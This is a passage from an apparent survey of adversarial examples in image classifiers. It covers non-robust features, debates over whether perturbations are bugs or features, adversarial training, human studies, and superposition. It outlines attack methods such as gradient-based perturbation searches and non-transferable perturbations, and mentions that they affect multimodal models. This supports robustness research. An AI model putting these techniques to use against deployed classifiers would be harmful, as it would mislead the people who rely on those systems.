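In one version of the experiment, each image's target class was random, so what a person sees in the picture had almost nothing to do with its new label. In the other, each class had a fixed target, the next class on the list, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every cat "deer". In this version, the visible content predicted the training labels perfectly, but a network that relied on it would label ordinary birds as cats and get nearly every test photograph wrong.

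| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine groups of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 is right 10% of the time. The baseline for the ImageNet column is higher because 118 of the 203 classes in the nine groups are dogs. If every class has equally many pictures, always answering "dog" is right about 58% of the time. But the new networks can't have learned to do this from their training labels. With random targets, "dog" was no more common than any other label, and with fixed targets, at most about a tenth of the pictures were labeled "dog".

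The fixed-target result on CIFAR-10 is more convincing, even though the accuracy is lower. Everything a person can see in those pictures leads to wrong answers, so the 43.7% accuracy must come from the perturbations. A difference image that looks like static can therefore contain patterns that occur in ordinary photographs of the target class often enough to predict the label. People can't recognize these patterns, but a second network can learn them and use them to classify unaltered photographs.

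The experiment partly supports an earlier suggestion that the apparent noise a network labels "baseball" contains a real baseball, too faint for humans to see. The noise may well contain something correlated with baseballs, but the result gives no evidence that it is round, white or stitched.

### Removing the non-robust features

If ordinary training uses whatever is useful, then pictures without non-robust features should produce a network that is harder to fool. Nobody knows how to edit such features out directly. Ilyas and colleagues instead used a network that adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, had already made resistant. For each training photograph *x*, they took a random other photograph and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps to

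minimize ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖

where *g* is the list of activations in the resistant network's last layer before the class scores. The adjusted picture x′ got the label of *x*. The features that the resistant network uses should then match the label, while everything else in the picture comes from a photograph chosen without regard to the label. As a control, they built a second set of pictures the same way with an ordinary network.

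| How they trained the network | Ordinary photographs | Perturbations up to 0.25 | Perturbations up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, pictures built with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, pictures built with the resistant network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

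Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the smaller perturbations from 4.5% to 48.2%. The vulnerability therefore can't be wholly due to the network's design or the training procedure, which were both ordinary. But 48.2% is still far below 82.5%, and that gap needs a separate explanation.

### Transfer

The same account may also be why perturbations transfer between networks. Two networks trained on different photographs from the same source will tend to learn the same useful patterns, including faint ones, so a perturbation that adds the faint pattern for "cat" will affect both. This would explain why perturbations made for one of Szegedy's digit networks, once enlarged, also fooled a network trained on the other half of the digits.

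Ilyas and colleagues tested a prediction of this idea. They trained five network designs on the fixed-target pictures, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. The designs that learned the most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This matches the prediction, though five designs is a small number.

### Other things the second network might have learned

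The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper in 2019, with the team's replies. The commenters largely reproduced the results, and most of the dispute was about how to interpret them.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that visible features can leak back into the random-target pictures. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can change it by 0.1. Random labels are initially unrelated to this feature, but the perturbation raises it by 0.1 when the target is "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 when the target is "dog", which leaves a weak correlation for the new network to learn. Using only ten robust features, Goh reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs after training on the random-target pictures. (Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that is the ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%.) With fixed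 targets, the same method scored 6.8%, worse than guessing. Leakage therefore somewhat inflates the random-target results but not the fixed-target ones.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) shows that a network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, had it label the training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these photographs with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labeled pictures of clothing as digits, so that a dress might become an "8". A second network, trained only on the clothing with these labels, then classified 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace concludes that the wrong labels pass on what the first network learned, a process called distillation.

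In *Discussion and Author Responses*, the original team (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts the description but denies that it is an objection. They argue that the second network can only learn features that the first one used, and if those were useless on real photographs, the second network would do badly too. In Wallace's experiment, a moderately good network might call a horse a frog because the background is green, and a new network would then learn to associate green with frogs. That seems right, but the example also shows that a network can learn from wrong labels without relying on invisible patterns. The network must be relying on them in the fixed-target pictures, but only because the visible content there is misleading.

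### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations without useful patterns. To the usual loss for the target label, Nakkiran added a second term, using ten more networks trained for the same task:

minimize loss(x′, target) + average loss of the ten other networks (x′, true label)

The second term keeps the ten other networks correct, so the search avoids patterns that all of them read as the target class and looks for weaknesses of the one network. With changes of at most 8 gray levels out of 255 and fixed targets, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

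| Measurement | Ordinary perturbations | Nakkiran's perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives the target label | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Newly trained network gives it too | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the relabeled pictures gives ordinary photographs their correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| That network gives them the next label on the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new perturbations fool the network they were made for almost every time, but they don't transfer to other networks, and a second network trained on the perturbed images learns nothing useful from the perturbations. It learns from the visible content to label birds as cats.

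Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argue that some do, so fixing a network's bugs won't remove the problem. They also use Nakkiran's result against the distillation objection. In both sets of pictures, the labels match the first network's answers, but a second network learns to label ordinary photographs from only one set. Matching the first network's answers therefore can't be enough to teach the second network to do this.

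The last two rows of the table qualify the team's claim that its networks relied more on the faint patterns than on the misleading visible content. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary perturbations, the network relied more on the visible content, by 40.4% to 23.7%. When Nakkiran limited the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, the network relied slightly more on the faint patterns, by 33.2% to 27.3%. Which of the two a network relies on more seems to depend on the details of the attack.

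Nakkiran also built a dataset with no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. Each picture is all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of almost 0.9 per pixel value on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it had memorized nearly all of the 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to reverse its answer on almost every test picture. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile as it fit the wrong labels. Tanay and Griffin found much the same thing using black-and-white pictures with 5% noise.

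Two of the comments criticize the formal definition. Nakkiran calls it vacuous, because for every robust feature one can define a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, describes two types of mixture that meet the definition. In what Goh calls a containment, a useless pattern that is easy to change is added to a visible, robust feature. The sum counts as useful and non-robust, though the useful part is ordinary. In an ensemble, many weak, fragile patterns add up to one that predicts the label well.

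The relabeling experiment can distinguish ensembles from containments, although both fit the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. If the features were containments, a perturbation would reverse only the useless part, so the new network would attach the visible part to the wrong label and fail on ordinary photographs. The fixed-target networks succeeded, which makes ensembles the better candidate. Goh looked for useful, non-robust features among the simplest patterns that separate trucks from frogs and found none that stood out. Such features appeared only when Goh combined patterns. An ensemble of that kind would be hard to recognize in a difference image, because no single part of it predicts much.

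### How many adversarial examples are bugs

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how often ordinary attacks produce each kind. They call an adversarial example a bug if it doesn't work by adding or removing predictive features of the data. To identify bugs, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged their probabilities. Their score is

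distance between the copies' answers for the original and altered picture / average distance between their answers for ordinary pictures of the two classes

The score uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two lists of probabilities are identical. Suppose the attacked network classifies an altered bird image as a cat. If the other copies' outputs for the original and altered images differ by 0.04, and their outputs for ordinary birds and ordinary cats differ by 0.8 on average, the score is 0.04/0.8 = 0.05. The alteration hardly changed the other copies' outputs, so it is probably a bug. A score near 1 means that the alteration changed their outputs about as much as swapping the bird for a cat would.

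For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they counted how many of the successful attacks fell below three thresholds:

| Largest change per pixel value | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks with a score below 0.01 | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks with a score below 0.05 | 51.4% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Successful attacks with a score below 0.10 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
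| Network's accuracy under attack | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

At the smallest size, bugs account for between a quarter and two thirds of the successes, depending on the threshold. At 8 gray levels, they account for almost none. If the same is true of other networks, many of the smallest perturbations, the kind Szegedy and colleagues searched for, may be bugs. That would fit their digit experiment, where perturbations transferred much better once enlarged.

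The shares are probably too high. If the four copies are very confident that a picture shows a bird, adding a weak but real cat pattern may hardly change their probabilities, even if it changes the answer of the attacked network, which happened to be closer to its decision boundary. The score would count this as a bug. Crawford and colleagues expect the two kinds to lie on a continuous scale.

They have two better reasons for thinking that the two kinds differ. First, they made deliberately non-transferable examples with Nakkiran's method, then flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recolored them at random. The attacked network went back to the correct label for 86% of them, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time. Second, they used sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights that still work when changed slightly. It reduced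 the share of scores below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8% at the smallest size, but the average perturbation needed to change the predictive features stayed at about 3.3 gray levels. The method removed many of the bugs and left the features as fragile as before, which is good evidence that they are separate weaknesses.

Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabeling experiment. Accuracy was 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones. With perturbations designed to be bugs, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, respectively.

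### Patterns that only some learners use

The new networks described so far all learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the faint patterns also help networks that learn in other ways. They used the companion experiment's two sets of pictures, one built with an ordinary network and the other with a resistant one. They trained networks on these pictures with labels and with three other methods: contrastive learning, which trains a network to give two altered versions of one picture similar activations; masked image modeling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion, which trains it to remove added noise. They then trained a simple classifier on the activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original pictures.

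On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.79 for the pictures built with the resistant network and 0.31 for those with non-robust features. On a harder collection with 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.65 for learning from labels, 0.14 for diffusion and 0.07 for contrastive learning. Adversarial examples also transferred well between three designs trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the design was the same. A perturbation made for QuocNet, which learned without labels, would therefore probably have little effect on AlexNet.

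Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, not real features. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Learning a pattern that changes each pixel by two gray levels does little to help a network fill in missing patches, and contrastive learning trains a network to ignore details that cropping and recoloring disturb. Networks trained in these ways may miss the patterns because the patterns are faint, even if they predict the label well. The experiment does show that a feature's usefulness depends on the learner, which the definition of a useful feature does not take into account.

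### Small parts of visible things

A pattern that people can't read can still be related to something they recognize. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of meaningful ones, such as the texture of a dog's nose. People recognize the nose when they see the whole dog, but traces of its texture scattered over a picture of a ship would look like noise. Alternatively, the features may respond to accidental patterns in the dataset that have nothing to do with dogs.

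To test this, they trained networks on relabeled, perturbed pictures, so that only non-robust features would help, and tested the networks on pictures built with resistant networks, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the trained networks should do no better than guessing, which gives 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks scored 21% to 23% with random targets and 11% to 14% with fixed targets.

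The fixed-target margin is small, but the misleading visible content should have pushed the score below 10%. On nine groups of ImageNet classes, the fixed-target networks scored 22% to 24%. Springer and colleagues compare this with 11% for guessing, but that baseline is too low if the groups kept their unequal sizes. The evidence supports some entanglement between the two kinds of feature, but it doesn't show how much of a typical perturbation the entanglement accounts for.

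Entanglement could explain the gap in the companion experiment. Crawford and colleagues also found this gap. Under changes of up to 8 gray levels, an adversarially trained network was right 61.6% of the time, while a network trained in the ordinary way on pictures built with a resistant network was right only 2.0% of the time. About 90% of the successful attacks on the second network scored above 0.10, so they exploited non-robust features rather than bugs. The network had again learned such features, from pictures that were supposed to contain none. If a robust feature consists partly of small fragile ones, any picture that contains it also contains them, and ordinary training can use the fragile features instead of the whole.

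### Real patterns or artifacts

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) connects the question of what sort of thing these patterns are to a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's. An emerald is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", yet only the second seems a sensible basis for prediction. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped people to notice properties that helped their ancestors survive, which gives some reason to trust green over grue. This reason doesn't extend to non-robust features, since people can't notice them at all. But Quine also expected mature science to stop relying on the human sense of similarity, so the strangeness of non-robust features doesn't by itself count against them.

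Non-robust features might be real patterns that most people can't see. Many animals have four types of color receptor, while most people have three, so the plumage in a bird's mating display can look striking to those animals and dull to us. Non-robust features might also be artifacts, which Buckner describes as systematic, reproducible patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. A lens flare, for example, isn't random noise, but it isn't part of the scene either.

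The relabeling experiment can't settle the question because artifacts can be useful for prediction. For example, a sum of smooth waves that approximates a signal with a sudden jump will overshoot at the jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower, but no finite number removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but gives the wrong value for the signal there. A network trained to find jumps could do well by using the overshoot, and its accuracy wouldn't prove that the original signal contains one.

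Buckner suggests sorting non-robust features into types and finding out which designs and training choices produce each type. Researchers did something similar with the checkerboard patterns that once made computer-generated pictures recognizable. They traced the patterns to the step size with which the generating network slides its grids of weights, and could then reduce them. Of Goh's two types, Buckner would keep ensembles and treat containments as artifacts, because a better feature can always replace a containment.

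A second suggestion is triangulation, which sociologists use when none of their methods is fully reliable. If very different methods find the same pattern in the same data, the pattern is less likely to be an artifact of any one method. In existing experiments, networks of different designs learn the same faint patterns, which suggests that the patterns are a real property of the photographs. But networks with different learning methods mostly don't, which suggests that the patterns are an artifact of learning from labels. Buckner warns that triangulation is hard to interpret until researchers know which choices matter. That problem arises here because the methods that give different results also differ in how sensitive they are to faint detail.

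Buckner also distinguishes the feeling of understanding that an explanation gives people from virtues such as precision, accuracy and independence from background conditions. "The altered bird contains patterns that usually accompany cats" may accurately explain why a network changed its label, but a person who reads it still won't know what to look for in the difference image.

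## Robustly trained networks and human viewers: when the difference can be read

When researchers train a network to resist small perturbations, changing its label takes a larger one, and the altered picture may begin to look to people like the class the network assigns. With an ordinary network, perturbations of that same larger size still look like noise, so the noisy look comes partly from how engineers usually train networks.

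Whether the difference can be read may also depend on the viewer. In several experiments, people slightly favored the label that a perturbation was meant to produce, even when no pixel value changed by more than two brightness levels.

### A worst case inside an average

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the training pictures. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst losses that small perturbations can cause. Mądry and colleagues express the goal as

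minimize over the weights: average over the pictures of [ max over permitted δ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

The part in brackets is an attack, which holds the weights fixed and searches for the most harmful perturbation δ of each picture. The rest is ordinary training on the attacked pictures with their correct labels. As the weights change, the old perturbations stop being the most harmful, so the computer must keep finding new ones. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of projected gradient descent per attack. Each weight update therefore took about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

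If the loss in brackets were small for every picture, no permitted perturbation could change a label. But projected gradient descent may miss the worst perturbation. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points near each of several pictures, and it kept reaching similar losses. Other attacks that follow gradients are therefore unlikely to do much better, though a rare perturbation that gradients don't lead to could still exist.

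Robust training requires a strong attack and a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a single large step, they withstood that step but not repeated ones. Some small networks that could learn from ordinary pictures gave every picture the same label after training against the stronger attack, which used repeated steps.

### Why faint patterns lose their weight

For a classifier that computes a single weighted sum, the worst case can be calculated directly, because it always lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If a measurement averages +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, and ε is 0.2, giving that measurement any weight lowers the worst-case score.

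The previous section's invented example had one such measurement, faint but consistent, and another that was large but variable. If the large measurement has a weight of 1, the results are:

| Weight on the faint measurement | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after the worst change of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 98.7% | 7.6% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 78.8% |

Ordinary training would choose the first row and adversarial training the second.

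*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) reports the same pattern in a linear classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels none. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the most strongly correlated pixels resisted perturbations even better than the adversarially trained one. This is good evidence that the weakly correlated pixels made the original classifier vulnerable to perturbations, at least in a classifier this simple.

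A robustly trained network relies only on patterns that differ between the classes by more than a perturbation can change them. People are more likely to see such patterns, but they may not have words for them.

### Perturbations that look like another class

Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradients of adversarially trained networks and saw the edges and other visible features of the pictured objects instead of the usual noise. They had only rescaled the values and clipped extreme ones, so the outlines didn't come from multiplying the gradients by the photograph, as they can in some heat maps.

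They next trained a network on nine groups of ImageNet classes to resist perturbations with a length of 1, then followed the gradient to make perturbations with a length of 40. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, these lengths correspond to typical changes of about 0.7 and 26 gray levels per pixel value. The altered pictures took on visible features of another class, and many could pass for members of it. Perturbations of length 40 made for an ordinary network still looked like noise on top of the original object, so size alone doesn't make a perturbation readable.

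The researchers judged the pictures by eye, without a blind test. Their perturbations were about 15 times as large as the ones that made AlexNet label pictures as ostriches. As they acknowledge, a change of that size can turn a picture into a member of another class, in which case it is no longer an adversarial example.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) give evidence that smaller changes can also be partly readable. They used the same procedure as Ilyas and colleagues, changing one photograph, x₁, until the network's activations matched those for another, x₂.

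With an ordinary network, the result usually still looked like x₁, although its activations were nearly those of x₂. With an adversarially trained network, the result looked like x₂, even when x₂ belonged to a class absent from the training pictures. When the researchers allowed only a small change to x₁, they couldn't match the activations closely, but some recognizable features of x₂ still appeared.

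Feature visualization is also easier with an adversarially trained network. It produced recognizable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs, without any of the constraints that an ordinary network requires. Similar patterns appeared whatever picture the researchers started from, and they matched the photographs that most activated the same unit. This may be why synthesized images helped Zimmermann's participants more when the network was adversarially trained.

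A perturbation that people can read helps explain the network it was made for, but adversarial training produces a different network from the one that made the original mistake. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues that networks that resist perturbations may still group pictures differently from people. It used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers to make its test pictures and evaluated 17 others.

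### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. In Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8%.

In the table below, the CIFAR-10 results come from Tsipras and colleagues and the ImageNet results from Engstrom and colleagues. Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary pictures, then on attacked ones:

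| Pictures and limit on the perturbation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels per value | 92.2%, 1.0% | 89.6%, 69.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 levels per value | 92.2%, 0.1% | 86.5%, 57.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per value | 92.2%, 0.0% | 79.6%, 41.9% |
| Nine groups of ImageNet classes, length 3 | 98.0%, 4.7% | 92.4%, 81.9% |
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes, length 3 | 76.1%, 0.1% | 57.9%, 35.2% |

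A perturbation of length 3 amounts to about 2 gray levels per pixel value, only slightly more than the typical change in the ostrich pictures. Even after training against perturbations of that size, the ImageNet network mislabeled almost two thirds of the attacked photographs.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that some data make this trade-off unavoidable. They imagine a task with one robust feature, which agrees with the label 95% of the time, and a great many faint ones, each only weakly related to the label. Averaging the faint features gives an accuracy of more than 99%, but a perturbation twice the size of their average signal reverses them all. For any classifier on this task,

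accuracy under attack ≤ 19 × ordinary error rate

A classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary examples can therefore be right at most 19% of the time under attack. At an ordinary accuracy of 96%, the limit is 76%. More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack is in the task itself.

The proof doesn't show that photographs are like this. People recognize most photographs accurately and resist being misled by tiny changes, which suggests that a classifier could also be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks are more accurate than people on some collections of pictures, perhaps because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. Adversarial training also doesn't always reduce ordinary accuracy. With few training pictures, especially of digits, it improved accuracy, apparently because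 it made the network less likely to rely on patterns that appeared by chance in a small sample.

### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually compare robust networks on a public leaderboard called RobustBench. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes the leaderboard's standard test, AutoAttack, as a group of attacks that work without tuning for each network. This matters because a network can withstand one badly chosen attack and fail against another. The attacks can usually change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet.

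Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered photographs. In *VanillaBench* (2026), 30 robust ImageNet networks were on average 17.9 percentage points less accurate on these photographs than the best ordinary network and 9.5 points less accurate than the median one. The top-ranked robust network was 12.2 points less accurate than the best ordinary one. These comparisons are imperfect because the networks differ in design, but the gap was still substantial when each robust network was paired with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design.

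Crawford's adversarially trained network scored 61.6% under attack on CIFAR-10 in 2026, better than Mądry's 45.8% in 2017, though the networks and attacks differ. Crawford's network still mislabeled more than a third of the pictures.

Larger networks and more data help to some extent. Mądry and colleagues found that wider networks could fit the attacked pictures better, and later studies found that networks trained on more pictures resist attacks better. But ordinary large-scale training isn't enough, as DINOv2's fall to zero accuracy shows.

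Models that handle both images and text are probably still affected. Fort's perturbations could change CLIP's answers, and many current models process images with a vision transformer, whose weaknesses remain when text is added.

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, looked inside a vision transformer trained on ImageNet before and after training it further on 10,000 blurred or noisy photographs. They use "adversarial" to mean blur and random noise rather than perturbations chosen to cause errors. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9% to 75.3% but made almost no difference on noisy ones. Training on noise likewise made almost no difference on blurred photographs. Accuracy on unaltered photographs also barely changed.

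The correct label emerged in earlier layers after this training, but the network's features seemed much the same. Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on activations near the end of the network and measured how similar a photograph's features were to those of its blurred copy. The similarities were nearly identical before and after the extra training, even though accuracy on blurred photographs had risen by more than ten points. Either the improvement didn't depend on these features, or the measurement missed the changes that mattered. The study doesn't test adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues define it, because its training doesn't search for the worst-case change to each image before averaging the loss.

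### Pictures shown for 63 milliseconds

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether perturbations made to fool networks also affect people. They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, because patterns that fool many networks seemed more likely to affect people too. They also blurred the networks' input to imitate the eye, which sees less detail away from the center of gaze.

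Each of 38 people saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of a high-contrast pattern, and then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels, so people could notice them, but someone with more time would generally still see the original animal or vegetable.

A strong perturbation might cause mistakes just by making the picture worse. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and texture but meant it no longer lined up with the picture. The upside-down perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of the pictures, while the upright ones succeeded on 57% to 89%.

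People made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the upside-down ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, analyzed the same data and put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. Not everyone showed the effect; for cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people did.

Elsayed and colleagues also ran trials in which neither answer was correct, such as showing an airplane with a perturbation toward "dog" and asking whether it was a cat or a dog. People chose the label the perturbation targeted more often than chance in all three pairs of classes. The perturbations were slightly stronger in these trials, up to 40 levels. This result is harder to explain by poor picture quality, which gives no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat".

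In an untimed version of the cat and dog task, people were wrong on 13.5% of the pictures with upright perturbations and 8.9% of the controls, so hurried viewing doesn't fully explain the errors. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that the upright perturbations may have covered details that distinguish cats from dogs.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess what a machine had called a picture. Their first experiment used 48 synthetic pictures that AlexNet labeled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob that it called a bagel. People chose between AlexNet's label and a random label from another picture, and they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

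People may simply have matched colors, since a bagel is golden too. Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with AlexNet's second-ranked label, which for the blob was "pretzel". For 71% of the pictures, most people still preferred the top-ranked label. In a harder version with all 48 labels shown, AlexNet's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the pictures, compared with about 10% expected from guessing.

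Some of their other figures sound stronger than they are. For example, they report that 88% of people did better than chance in the harder version. Guessing gives one right answer out of 48 on average, so two right answers would beat chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed data from an earlier study and ran five new experiments. They found that agreement between people and networks was much weaker than earlier work had reported and varied with the pictures and the design of the test. For some well-known ways of making adversarial images, people didn't agree with the networks at all.

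The pictures Zhou and Firestone used also differ from the ostrich pictures. Most had visible shapes, textures or patches, and some altered digits had as many as 14% of their pixels changed. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in Goodfellow's panda, even with only two labels to choose from. They suggest this may be due to the limits of eyes and screens rather than the way people recognize objects.

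### Unlimited time and two gray levels

Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller perturbations and removed the time limit. People saw two copies of the same photograph with different perturbations and chose the one that looked more like a named class. The original object was the same in both, so it couldn't decide the answer. Each of the three main experiments had nearly 400 participants and used limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. The last column gives the 95% range for how far people's choices leaned toward the network's answer, in percentage points above 50%:

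| The two copies | Question | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like to networks, and the same cat made less so | Which is more cat-like? | 3 to 5 |
| A photograph perturbed toward another class, and the same photograph with that perturbation mirrored | Which is more like the other class? | 5 to 7 |
| A photograph perturbed toward one wrong class, and the same photograph perturbed toward another | Which is more like one of those classes? | 5 to 7 |

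People might have chosen the sharper picture in the first experiment and the more distorted one in the second. The third experiment is the most convincing because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on which class the question named, and a general preference for one picture can't produce that result. Its weakness is that people may have to answer an odd question, such as which of two omelets looks more like a cat.

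The effect grew with the size of the perturbation, but the experiments detected it even at 2 levels, close to the 1.7 of the ostrich pictures. In the third experiment, people chose the expected picture 52% of the time at that size, and a network that the researchers hadn't used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If every choice were either informed by the perturbation or a coin toss, the perturbation would have informed 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's.

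In a further experiment with changes of up to 16 levels, people preferred perturbations made with vision transformers to those made with convolutional networks. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to choose the perturbation with more edges.

### A shared sensitivity too weak to read

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks respond to some of the same subtle regularities in natural pictures. Their results support this and fit the finding that a second network can learn to recognize cats from perturbations alone. If a faint pattern does accompany cats in photographs, a person who has seen many cats might become slightly sensitive to it too.

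But the researchers chose perturbations that were especially likely to affect people, designing them to fool six networks at once and to keep working after the picture was rotated, shifted or resized. An ostrich perturbation only had to fool AlexNet, and it was as small as the search could make it. It may rely more on AlexNet's quirks, which would have no effect on people. The experiments therefore don't show that anyone is sensitive to the ostrich perturbations, even though some of the perturbations they used were about as small.

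An effect of two percentage points also doesn't make a difference image readable. It showed up only because hundreds of people answered many questions, and one person's answers would look like guesses. The participants knew which class to look for, but someone looking at a difference image has to work that out.

AlexNet's perturbations still look like noise when magnified, so limited eyesight can't be the main reason that the difference image is unreadable, though it could explain why people miss a change of two levels within a photograph. A more direct test would be to show people magnified perturbations without the photographs and ask which of two labels each was meant to produce.

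## Overlapping features in ResNet18 and small vision transformers

The relabeling experiment showed that some perturbations contain patterns that predict labels, but it didn't explain why such faint patterns change a network's scores so much. According to a newer proposal, the cause is how the network stores features. If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap. A perturbation can then affect one feature by slightly changing many unrelated ones.

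### More features than dimensions

A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular, and that number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition means storing more features than dimensions by using overlapping directions. It is practical when most features are absent from most pictures, because overlapping features then seldom interfere. For example, most positions in a photograph don't contain a dog's ear.

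Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in networks small enough to understand completely. Each network receives a list *x* of feature values, compresses it into a shorter list *h*, and tries to restore the original:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each column of *W* is one feature's direction. The researchers set how often each feature was absent (a value of 0), and otherwise gave it a random value between 0 and 1. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were always present, and it gave them perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

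The pentagon works because the cut-off at zero and a negative bias remove most of the interference. Neighboring directions overlap by 0.31, and the others by −0.81. With directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.31, the network restores two inputs as follows:

| Features present at strength 1 | Values for features 1 to 5 before the bias | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | Feature 1, at 0.69 |
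| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | Feature 2, at 0.31 |

The first output is correct apart from its size, which trained networks compensate for by making the directions slightly longer. The second output contains a feature that was absent and neither of the two that were present. This error persists through training because any given pair occurs together in only 1% of the examples, but an attacker can choose that pair every time.

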